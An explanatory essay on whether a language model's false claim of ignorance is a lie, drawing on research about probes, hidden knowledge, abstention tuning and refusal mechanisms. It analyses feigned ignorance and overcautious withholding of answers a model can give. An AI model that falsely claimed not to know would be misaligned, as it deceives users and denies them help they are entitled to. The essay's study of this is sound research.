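# Is a Language Model's False "I Don't Know" a Lie?

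## What it means for a model to say "I don't know"

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions correctly, but sometimes they reply "I don't know". That reply is usually welcome, because the model might otherwise invent an answer. But researchers have found cases where a model withholds an answer that it can produce when they ask in another way. Such a reply may be a *false claim of ignorance*, a statement such as "I don't know" from a speaker who does know the answer. We would naturally suspect a person who made such a claim of lying, but it is much less clear what to suspect with a model. It might be wrong in good faith about what it knows, or it might produce the words without their reporting anything.

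### From a prompt to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the prompt), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. If the answer $a$ to a question $q$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, then

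$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

A language model assigns a probability to the sentence "I don't know" in the same way it assigns one to an author's name. The procedure does not distinguish a report about the model from a report about literature.

A single reply is weak evidence of what a model can or cannot answer, because the software picks tokens by chance and the same question can yield different replies. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, but in practice the replies can still differ. Thinking Machines' 2025 blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80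 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and this changes the rounding.

Researchers therefore use *resampling*, which means asking the same question many times, or again under a changed prompt, to see how often the right answer appears. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked three models 4,000 short factual questions, told them that "I don't know" was allowed, and collected one greedy answer and five sampled ones per question. One of their categories contains the questions where the greedy answer was an *abstention* (any reply that withholds an answer) but at least one sampled answer was correct. They point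 out that six tries are few. If the right answer has a 5% chance of appearing in any one sample, all five samples will miss it 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). They also warn that their labels show whether a correct answer is reachable, not whether the model knows the fact.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as repeating it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares instructions that include one telling the model never to abstain, because an abstention will count as incorrect, and one telling it to say "I don't know" if it does not know. A model could easily give an answer under the first instruction and withhold it under the second.

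### Activations, probes and abstention tuning

Researchers can also look inside the model. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations* (also called the hidden state). Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, has 36 layers and produces 2,560 numbers per token at each layer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a typical one. They take the activations $x$ at the last token of the question, before the model has produced any word of a reply, and fit a formula that predicts whether the model's answer will be correct:

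$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Other probes take the question together with a candidate answer and score whether the candidate is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe of this kind in *Inside-Out*. On 9% of their questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although resampling the model 1,000 times never produced that answer. An *encoded answer* is one that researchers can recover from a model's activations or output probabilities, whether or not the model gives it.

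A successful probe shows that a researcher can read the information in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Sadeghi and Becker tested something close to this by *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. The pattern that best detected true answers shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as a cruder pattern did, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. So even if a probe finds the author's name, or signs that the model can supply it, the model may not be using that fact when it produces "I don't know".

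One source of a model's "I don't know" is *abstention tuning*, training that rewards a model for withholding answers to questions it seems unable to answer. An and colleagues describe the usual method. Developers ask the model many questions and build a training set from its answers, keeping the correct ones and replacing the incorrect ones with "I don't know". But a question counts as known if the model guesses correctly by luck, and as unknown if the model gives the right answer in the wrong format. The second error teaches the model to claim ignorance of things it could have answered. To reduce such sorting errors, An and colleagues keep only the quarter of the questions on which a probe gives the clearest result.

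### An invented example

In a simple invented case, a user asks a model who wrote a certain novel, and the model replies "I don't know". The user then asks again in 100 fresh conversations, adding each time that the model must give a name. The model names the right author in 80 of them and various other novelists in the remaining 20.

Luck can't explain 80 correct answers in 100, because there are thousands of novelists and a blind guess would almost never name the right one. Still, those answers came from a prompt with an extra instruction, and they don't show what happened inside the model when it produced the original reply. A prior question is whether being right 80 times in 100 amounts to knowing who wrote the novel. If it doesn't, "I don't know" was true and there is nothing left to explain. We assume for now that it does.

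The nearest experimental parallel is from Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three commercial models logic problems with the answers "True" and "False", then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" about a third of the time, though every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers removed that option from the problems the models had answered "Unknown", the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If we make the crude assumption that the models could solve a share $k$ of these problems and guessed on the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, which makes $k$ about a third. On that assumption, the models were hiding a solution in about a third of their abstentions and nothing in the rest.

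### "I don't know" and its relatives

Several replies serve a similar purpose in conversation but mean different things. "I don't know who wrote it" is about the speaker, and it is false if the speaker knows. "Nobody knows who wrote it" is about everyone. It may be true of an anonymous medieval romance, but it is false of the novel in the example, even if the model has never come across the book. "The question has no answer" is about the question. It might be true because there is no such novel, or because two novels share the title and the user has not said which one they mean. "I am not sure who wrote it" is also about the speaker, but it is weaker than "I don't know". Someone who has the right name in mind and is 80% confident in it could honestly say they are not sure. A speaker who says "I won't discuss that" is announcing a decision and may know the answer.

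Of these, only "I don't know" and "I am not sure" describe the speaker's own state of knowledge. "Nobody knows" implies that the speaker doesn't know, but it can be false even when the speaker doesn't. The first two are therefore the only *self-reports* (statements by a speaker about its own states or abilities) of the kind at issue here.

Much of the research does not separate "I don't know" from other ways of declining to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer and sorts its causes into defects of the query, limits of the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models hold back when they should, counts "I don't know" and "I can't answer" alike. Five of its six situations involve questions that are faulty, subjective or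 beyond anyone's knowledge; only one, questions about events after the model's training, involves a gap in the model itself. This is fine for measuring reliability, but a good score is little evidence that a model really doesn't know when it says "I don't know". Prompts also blur the distinction. One in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain or doesn't know. A model that follows this instruction may say "I don't know" to mean "I am not sure", because the user gave it no other way to say so.

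In the logic problems used by Ling and colleagues, "Unknown" officially means that the premises do not settle the conclusion, which is a claim about the problem. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models attributed them to the problem in 94.6 to 100% of cases. Taken at face value, most of the abstentions were therefore false statements that the question has no answer. When the researchers worded the extra option as "I don't know" instead, the models chose it about as often.

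Different kinds of abstention seem to come from partly different places inside a model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. For example, they paired "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up title. Other pairs contrast clear with ambiguous questions, and harmless with harmful requests. For each kind, they subtracted the average activations for the answerable questions from the average for the others to get a direction in activation space. Steering Qwen3-4B along these directions raised or lowered how often it abstained.

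The three directions overlapped only a little. Their cosine similarities, which would be 1 for identical directions, were between 0.09 and 0.19 at the layers where steering worked best. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically score around 0.02, so the overlap is probably real, but small. It still affected the model's answers. When the researchers subtracted the harmful-request direction during a question about a made-up film character, the model stopped saying that it could not recall the character and named an invented actress. This is limited evidence about ignorance, though, because "I don't know" is not quite the right reply to a question about *Starlight Reverie* either; the model should say that there is no such novel.

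### Four readings of the reply

At least four accounts fit the earlier example, in which the model replied "I don't know" and then named the author 80 times out of 100.

The first reading is that the model lied. On most definitions, a liar says something they believe to be false, so it isn't enough that the model encodes the answer. It would also have to believe that it knows the author's name and still present "I don't know" as true. This would be *feigned ignorance*, a claim of ignorance that conceals an answer the speaker believes it has. A defender of this reading would need evidence that the model had this belief when it replied, separate from the evidence that the name was retrievable. It would help if the model admitted to knowing the author when it had no reason to hide that knowledge.

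Alternatively, the model made an honest mistake about itself, like a quiz contestant who says she has no idea, then gives the right name when the host presses her for a guess. This reading requires the model to have something like an assessment of its own knowledge, and that assessment must be wrong. We would then expect the same error elsewhere, for instance if the model gives a low figure when the user asks how likely its answer is to be right, or prefers to look the author up. The strongest version also requires *introspection*, meaning self-report that depends causally on the state reported and not only on outward cues such as the wording of the question. Ling and colleagues use "introspective gap" for a mismatch between their models' ability and self-report, but we can't tell from that mismatch alone whether the models made any inward assessment.

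The reply may instead have been a *stock phrase*, said because the situation calls for it and without checking whether it is true. A shop assistant who says "no idea, sorry" to every question about another department may well know some of the answers. The evidence for this would be a reply that depends on how the question or prompt is worded and stays the same whether or not the model has the answer. One result points this way. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", their models chose that word nearly as often. But the same models picked "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the correct answer, so the choice depends at least partly on the problem itself.

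The last possibility is that the model has no attitude either way about whether it knows who wrote the novel, just as a library catalogue contains the author's name but has no view on whether it does. This differs from the stock-phrase reading, which allows that the model has a perfectly good opinion about what it knows but doesn't consult it. If the model has no such opinion, its reply can't be a lie or express a mistaken belief, because both require it to take some view of its own knowledge. This absence would be hard to show, and the best evidence would probably be failure across many tests. The model's confidence figures would swing with trivial rewording, its choices about when to look things up would bear no relation to what it can answer, and no internal state would both track its ability and shape what it does. Even one stable pattern of the right sort would count against this reading.

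## What counts as having the answer

"I don't know" is false only if the speaker knows. So far we have assumed that a model knows who wrote a novel if it names the right author 80 times out of 100.

Someone knows who wrote *Middlemarch* if she knows at least one true answer, such as "George Eliot" or "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name). When she says that she doesn't know who wrote it, she denies knowing any true answer, so knowing one makes her claim false, even if she has never heard the other name. Someone who is certain that Charles Dickens wrote *Middlemarch* doesn't know who wrote it, so if she says "I don't know" to dodge the question, what she says happens to be true. The same goes for someone who can only rule Dickens out. So to show that a model's "I don't know" is false, the evidence has to concern a correct name. It isn't enough to show that the model was holding back some name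 or that it can spot a bad answer.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe picked out correct answers that 1,000 samples had missed, define knowledge in a way that applies to a model's activations as well as its output. They take a question, collect plausible answers, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Some scoring method based on the model then gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

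$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In one of their real examples, they asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
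|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" beats three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so $K$ is 3/8. The next column ranks them by showing the model each candidate and asking whether it is correct. That gives 5/8, since the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count as a win. The probe gets all eight pairs right. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts when an internal score, such as a probe's, ranks answers better on average than every score based on the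 model's output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

A perfect $K$ doesn't require the probe to rate any answer as likely to be correct. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8%, and it rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right. $K$ was still perfect because the correct answers scored highest. But ranking the right answer first isn't enough for knowledge, just as someone who thinks Eliot is only slightly more likely than nine other doubtful candidates to have written *Middlemarch* doesn't know who wrote it.

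The full study used about 1,700 questions asking who wrote a book, who is married to someone, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these four kinds of question because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers from each of three open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), and used another model to grade them. When the samples did not include the reference answer, as happened for 64% of the questions, they added it by hand.

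On average the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best $K$ from the outputs, so if the outputs ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank about 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. In the extreme cases described earlier, which made up 9% of the questions, the probe gave its top rank to an answer that the model never generated. That share falls to 7.2% if we also require that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

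All of this concerns wrong answers, not claims of ignorance. The researchers told the models to answer and then studied the names they gave. The prompt for Llama and Mistral did allow "None" if the model could not answer. But the marking rules for the marriage questions treat any reply that doesn't name a person as incorrect, so "None" would be counted with the wrong spouses. If a model can have the right answer and still produce a wrong one, it can presumably also have it and produce "I don't know", but these numbers don't show how often that happens.

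### What lies behind "unsure"

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. Its prompt tells the model to say "unsure" if it doesn't know, and gives the capital of an invented country as an example. Under that instruction, "unsure" means "I don't know".

When a model replied "unsure", researchers went back to the point where its answer began and listed the most probable tokens there. They removed uninformative ones, including blanks and anything starting with "uns", then added the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. On questions about the most popular tenth of entities (the "head") from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, this method raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0%.

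Tao and colleagues describe these figures as recovery rates from "unsure" replies, but they seem to be accuracy over all the questions. Otherwise the starting figure would be zero, because an "unsure" is never a correct answer. If so, the filter recovered right answers to about 12 questions in every 100. The model had originally failed on about 89 in every 100. If all of those failures were "unsure" replies, the filter recovered right answers from about 13% of them. The share would be higher if some of the failures were wrong names.

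The other models did not gain as much. Llama-3-8B went from 9.8% to 13.6% on the same questions, and Mistral-7B from 16.5% to 16.7%. More than half of Llama-3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative, so a gain of 3.8 points means the filter found a right answer behind fewer than 8% of them. The model may have known the answer in the other cases, since the method tries only one continuation, but this result doesn't support the idea that models usually know the answer when they say they don't.

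Tao and colleagues also propose a much more generous measure, Hits@k, the share of questions where the right answer appears among the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 100$, Llama-3-70B scores 92.1% on the same DBpedia questions. I would not take this to mean that the model knows 92% of the answers, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. If the answer is Robert Louis Stevenson, then "Robin", "Lou" and "Jackson" all match. A hundred likely beginnings for a person's name will often include a match by accident, even if the model has no idea who the person is.

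The scores are also odd for a measure of knowledge. On popular books on GoodReads, Llama-3-8B scores 67.8% and the much larger Llama-3-70B only 44.2%. Tao and colleagues conclude that bigger models don't necessarily have richer memories, but it seems at least as likely that the measure reflects something other than memory. The filtering experiment is better evidence because the model has to finish the answer.

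### Correcting for guesses

Some of the recovered answers were probably lucky guesses. For questions with two options, we can estimate how many by the calculation we made for the logic problems. If a model's accuracy is $a$ and it guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know, the share of answers it knows is

$$k = 2a - 1.$$

With $m$ options instead of two, the same reasoning gives $k = (ma - 1)/(m - 1)$.

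This correction can change a result a lot. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J, an early open model, on three sets of two-option questions. On science exam questions, the model chose the right answer 84.1% of the time, which the formula corrects to 68% known. On CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, it scored 50.4%, which corrects to about 1%. A probe on the same model scored 71.0% on CREAK, which corrects to 42%.

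The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or knows nothing about it. Someone who is 75% sure of her answer to every question, and right that often, would score 75%. The formula would put the share of answers she knows at half, although she is certain of none. The formula also describes only a set of questions as a whole. If the result is that a model knew a third of the answers it withheld, we still can't tell which third.

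The formula that corrects for guesses can also miss information that a model has, if the model leans towards one option. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model said yes every time, so it scored 50%, which the formula corrects to 0%. But it usually gave "yes" a bigger lead over "no" when the conclusion did follow. When the researchers counted a reply as yes only if that lead passed a fitted cut-off, accuracy rose to 81.0%. A probe reached 89.8%. After correcting for guesses, the model knew 0%, 62% or 80% of the answers, depending on the measurement.

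A false "I don't know" could come about in the same way. The right author might be the most probable name while "I don't know" is more probable still. In that case the researchers could find the name in the output probabilities without a probe. Villuri and colleagues found that most of the "hidden" information in their yes-or-no task had reached the output probabilities, and nearly all of it had in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their tasks were artificial and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how far this applies to facts about novels.

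Blind guessing is not a worry for an open question such as who wrote a novel, but educated guesses are harder to rule out. A model might infer from the title that a book is an English country-house mystery and answer "Agatha Christie" 80 times out of 100. It might do the same for fifty other mysteries that Christie didn't write. The 100 replies in our example aren't independent guesses, because the same hunch can produce all of them. One check is to ask about similar novels by other people and about invented titles. If the model keeps giving the same name, its correct answer about the original novel is no sign of knowledge.

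### Whose knowledge a probe finds

An X-ray can show a doctor that a patient has a cracked rib, but the presence of that information in the patient's body doesn't mean he knows about it. Likewise, a probe may read information that the model never uses. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from the labels, since researchers usually train it on answers they have already marked as right or wrong.

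Liu and colleagues found some support for the worry about labels. Their probes learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs, it beat the probe on two of the three question sets.

Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the training questions, so their probe can't simply have memorised who wrote what. They also made it rank different answers to the same question, which is harder than recognising that a question is easy. But the probe may still have relied on a shortcut. The correct answers in its training data all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones came from sampling the model at a high temperature. In the cases where the model never produced a correct answer, the reference answer came from the dataset and the other answers came from the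 model. A probe that had partly learned what a dataset answer looks like would favour the reference answer. This is only a suspicion, but when Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to it. The paper's version uses a model's internal states to detect which of several candidate answers it recognises, without needing labelled truths. Across eight models, it found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 70 to 87%, compared with 25% for chance and 28 to 40% on questions the models didn't know. The signal stayed high when a model hid an answer and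 dropped when researchers used training to remove the knowledge. So it seems to track what the model has learned, although recognising an answer in a list is easier than recalling it.

To count as the model's own knowledge, the information should also make some difference to what the model does. The model needn't be able to produce the answer. People with a word on the tip of their tongue know it, and they can usually pick it out when they hear it. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues found that in every setting, their models ranked answers better by judging candidates than by how readily they produced them. But Gemma couldn't pick out the maker of the Volvo bus. It gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% when asked whether each was correct, and only the probe distinguished them. I don't think that is enough to say that Gemma knew who makes the bus.

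Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that some earlier researchers had been too quick to take such mismatches between a probe and a model's output as a sign that the model lies. In what they called "confabulation", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe's confidence is low. In "heterogeneity", the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output on others. They reserved "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and added that even these don't show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. For GPT2-XL and GPT-J, most mismatches were of the first two kinds. Only the CREAK dataset produced many "deception" cases, and the probe made many errors of its own there. The models are old and neither had "I don't know" as an option, but the same caution applies. If a probe leans towards Eliot and the model says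 "I don't know", the probe may have found only a leaning, not an answer that the model is withholding.

### When another prompt brings the answer out

Evidence from changed prompts has a different weakness. Strictly speaking, the model in our example showed only what it can do when the user insists on a name.

I think the objection is strong when the new prompt contains information about the answer. An instruction to give a name gives no information about who wrote the novel. But if the prompt included a passage about the author's life, the model might need that passage to find the name.

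*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of ability in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it usually gets it right in at least one of two prompts that include about 100 words leading up to the fact in the original article. The model *knows* the fact if it usually gets it right in all four ordinary questions, which ask about the fact in both directions, with two phrasings for each. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and another might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. "Usually" means in more than half of the replies that could be marked right or wrong.

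The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to directly recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing them often did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when it didn't.

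Neither standard quite fits "I don't know who wrote it". Encoding is too easy to meet, because the model gets a long stretch of preceding text that the user's question didn't provide. Knowing, as Calderon and colleagues define it, is too strict, because you can know who wrote *Middlemarch* and still fail to name it when someone asks which novel by Eliot is about a young doctor and a country town. To test a claim of ignorance, we should ask the same question in the same direction, with different wording or instructions, and add nothing that helps identify the answer.

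A strong model's behaviour under one prompt is decent evidence about the state behind its behaviour under another, at least in some kinds of judgement. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this with cases about kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. Each case had 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's replies to estimate how strongly it believed something was true, then used that estimate to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the actual replies in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. They were much worse for weaker models. The study did not test recall of facts or replies of "I don't know".

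### Working it out

A person asked "What is 17 times 23?" may say "I don't know" and then work out that it is 391. Her first reply was true because, although she had everything she needed to find the answer, she didn't know it until she had done the calculation. We might call her lazy, but we wouldn't say she had falsely claimed ignorance.

The same distinction applies to models, most clearly in logic problems. When a model chooses an added "Unknown" option on a problem it could solve, it may not have solved it yet. Factual questions can need working out too, as when a model must identify a novel's author before it can say where the author was born. *Before the Word* (2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions like this. The model identified the intermediate person in its early layers, but the second step happened late. When the researchers copied activations from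 a later layer back into an earlier one, they corrected up to 66% of the previously wrong answers. The model had failed to combine the two facts in time, which is quite different from knowing the final answer and withholding it.

Still, a model that answers only after some thought may be recalling the answer rather than deriving it. When someone says "give me a second, I know this" and then produces the name, we accept that she knew it all along. Calderon and colleagues found that "thinking", the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer, helped models built for it to answer questions about 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Since each of these facts takes a single step, they argue that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored. I find that fairly convincing, although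 a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

The intermediate text can sometimes help us tell whether a model derived an answer or retrieved it. If the model recalls that the novel is a sequel, then recalls who wrote the original, and concludes that the same person probably wrote both, it has derived the author. If it goes through a few half-remembered details and then gives the name, that looks more like retrieval. We don't need to decide in our example, as long as the model gives the name straight away.

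### What would make the claim false

Suppose the model keeps naming the right author when the user rewords the question, and rarely gives that name for similar novels or invented titles. Suppose it also picks the author out of a list, and answers without writing any intermediate text. Then I would say that it knows who wrote the novel in the sense that a quiz contestant does, and that its "I don't know" was false.

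The 20 wrong names don't rule this out. Calderon and colleagues require only that more than half of the replies be right, and they report that their findings don't depend much on that threshold. But there is no exact cut-off. If the question were about the dose of a dangerous drug, we might not count being right 80% of the time as knowledge.

The model's "I don't know" would be true if it offered the same author for every novel of that type, or found the name only after the user pasted in a passage that pointed to it. It would also be true if the model still had to infer the author from other facts. If a probe ranked the author first but the model could neither produce nor recognise the name, I would treat the case as undecided.

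A probe is more useful alongside the other evidence. A probe on the first conversation could show that the author's name was already available when the model replied, which the 100 later conversations can't show. The model's "I don't know" could then be false whether or not the model knew that it knew the name.

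## Why models claim ignorance of answers they have

Some developers deliberately train models to deny knowledge of politically sensitive events. But a model can also falsely say "I don't know" without anyone intending it, and one cause is training meant to make it honest about its limits.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

In abstention tuning, developers usually give the model one try at each question before marking it as known or unknown, which can mislabel questions the model can usually answer. Suppose there are 1,000 questions like the one about the novel, each of which the model would get right in 80 samples out of 100. If developers sort them by one sampled answer each, they will mark about 200 as unknown and train the model to claim ignorance on those. This also affects the other 800, because nothing in the questions themselves distinguishes the two groups. A model that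 fitted this training data as well as possible would say "I don't know" about 20% of the time on every question of this kind.

An and colleagues found a similar blurred middle in real training data. Their probe separated known from unknown questions well when its score was extreme, but it did little better than chance on the questions closest to its dividing line.

A stricter method is to ask each question ten times and keep it only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong. In the invented example, the chance of ten right answers is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and the chance of ten wrong ones is practically zero. Developers would keep about 107 questions, all correctly marked as known, and discard the other 893. This removes the mislabelled questions but leaves the model with hardly any training on questions it gets right most of the time. Whether it claims to know the answers to those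 questions depends on how it generalises from the clear cases.

The stricter sorting helped only a little. An and colleagues gave each tuned model one score from 0 to 100 for how well it answered what it knew and abstained on the rest. On trivia questions, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 after ordinary tuning, 76.2 after tuning on the ten-sample sort, and 77.6 after tuning on the questions that a probe separated most clearly.

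Another of their tests gives an idea of how many correct answers a model loses through tuning. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. The original model always answered, so we can compare its results with those of versions that could abstain. The last two columns below are calculated from the other figures by subtraction.

| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Fall in correct answers |
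|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | |
| Told in the prompt to abstain if uncertain | 58.1% | 17.9% | 24.0% | 13.1 points |
| Ordinary abstention tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% | 10.2 points |
| Tuning on probe-selected questions | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% | 15.4 points |

If tuning rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, then more than a third of the abstentions after ordinary tuning (10.2 out of 27.2) replaced an answer that the original model got right. After tuning on probe-selected questions, the share was 44%, although that version had the best combined score of the four. The cleaner training data made the model more cautious here, so it withheld more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. The share was highest with the prompt, at more than half, even though the prompt didn't change the model.

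Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, so the share of false claims of ignorance would be lower. But developers can't avoid the trade-off just by choosing a different mix of examples. When An and colleagues varied the proportion of "I don't know" replies in a training set of 20,000 examples, models trained on more of these replies gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

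### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Research on the inside of models suggests a second cause. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers a question about a person. They describe its activations in terms of *features*, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a famous name, or push the reply in a recognisable direction. One group of features, active by default, pushes the model towards declining to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default group, and the model answers.

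In this account, a model says "I don't know" by default, not because it has looked for an answer and found nothing. It answers only if it recognises the name in the question, which switches the refusal off. Recognition is a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact. Plenty of people recognise the name George Eliot without knowing where she was born.

The mechanism can fail in two ways. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for instance, may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question, and then the model makes something up. In the opposite failure, a name would not be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model would falsely claim ignorance of a fact it could have produced if it had gone on to answer.

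According to Itai and colleagues' summary of the work on Claude, researchers induced both kinds of failure, refusals and invented answers, by intervening on this mechanism. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024) reports a similar result using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along them made the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew.

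The steering experiment comes close to producing a false "I don't know" on demand. The researchers changed the model's recognition signal and presumably left its stored facts intact. The experiment shows that a weak recognition signal is enough to make the model refuse, but not how often the signal is too weak in ordinary use.

This account would fit the example of the novel well. If the title produces only a weak recognition signal, that signal may not be enough to override the default refusal in the first conversation. The instruction to give a name might then overcome the refusal without adding to the model's stored information about the book. To test this, researchers would have to measure the recognition signal in the first conversation, then strengthen it and see whether the author's name appears without any new instruction.

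### Partly shared directions for refusing

Models also withhold answers because a question is ambiguous or a request is harmful. Itai and colleagues found directions for these cases and for missing knowledge, and those directions overlap slightly, so we can't study "I don't know" entirely on its own.

Their experiments with Qwen3-4B included questions the model should answer. At some layers, adding an abstention direction made the model decline more of these questions, while adding random directions had no clear effect. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained on made-up people and places but hardly affected its refusals of harmful requests. Each of the other two directions affected abstention on both kinds of question besides its own. The scoring counted all abstentions alike, so the results don't show how often steering produced "I don't know" rather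 than a request for clarification.

Son, Kim and colleagues found a much larger overlap in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). They built 213 sets of four matched prompts, each with one asking about something that doesn't exist, one asking for something real but sensitive, and two harmless ones for comparison. They calculated one direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for refusals due to safety. In six models the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.70 to 0.79, while Itai and colleagues got 0.19 for roughly the same pair.

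Part of the gap may arise because Son and colleagues report the layer where the overlap was greatest, while Itai and colleagues compared the directions that steered best, which came from different layers. The prompts matter too. One of Son and colleagues' templates asks how to find someone's phone number, and the made-up version asks for the number of a person who doesn't exist. A model might treat such requests partly as a privacy problem, which would make the two kinds of refusal look more alike than they usually are.

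Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a part of its own, and found that the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the cosine. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the part of each that lies along the line midway between them has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

For $c = 0.70$ this is 0.92. It is 0.71 even for two directions with no overlap ($c = 0$), so a high number here is not very impressive.

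Their probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from harmless requests also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge cases did poorly on the safety cases, at 58 to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers determine the grounds.

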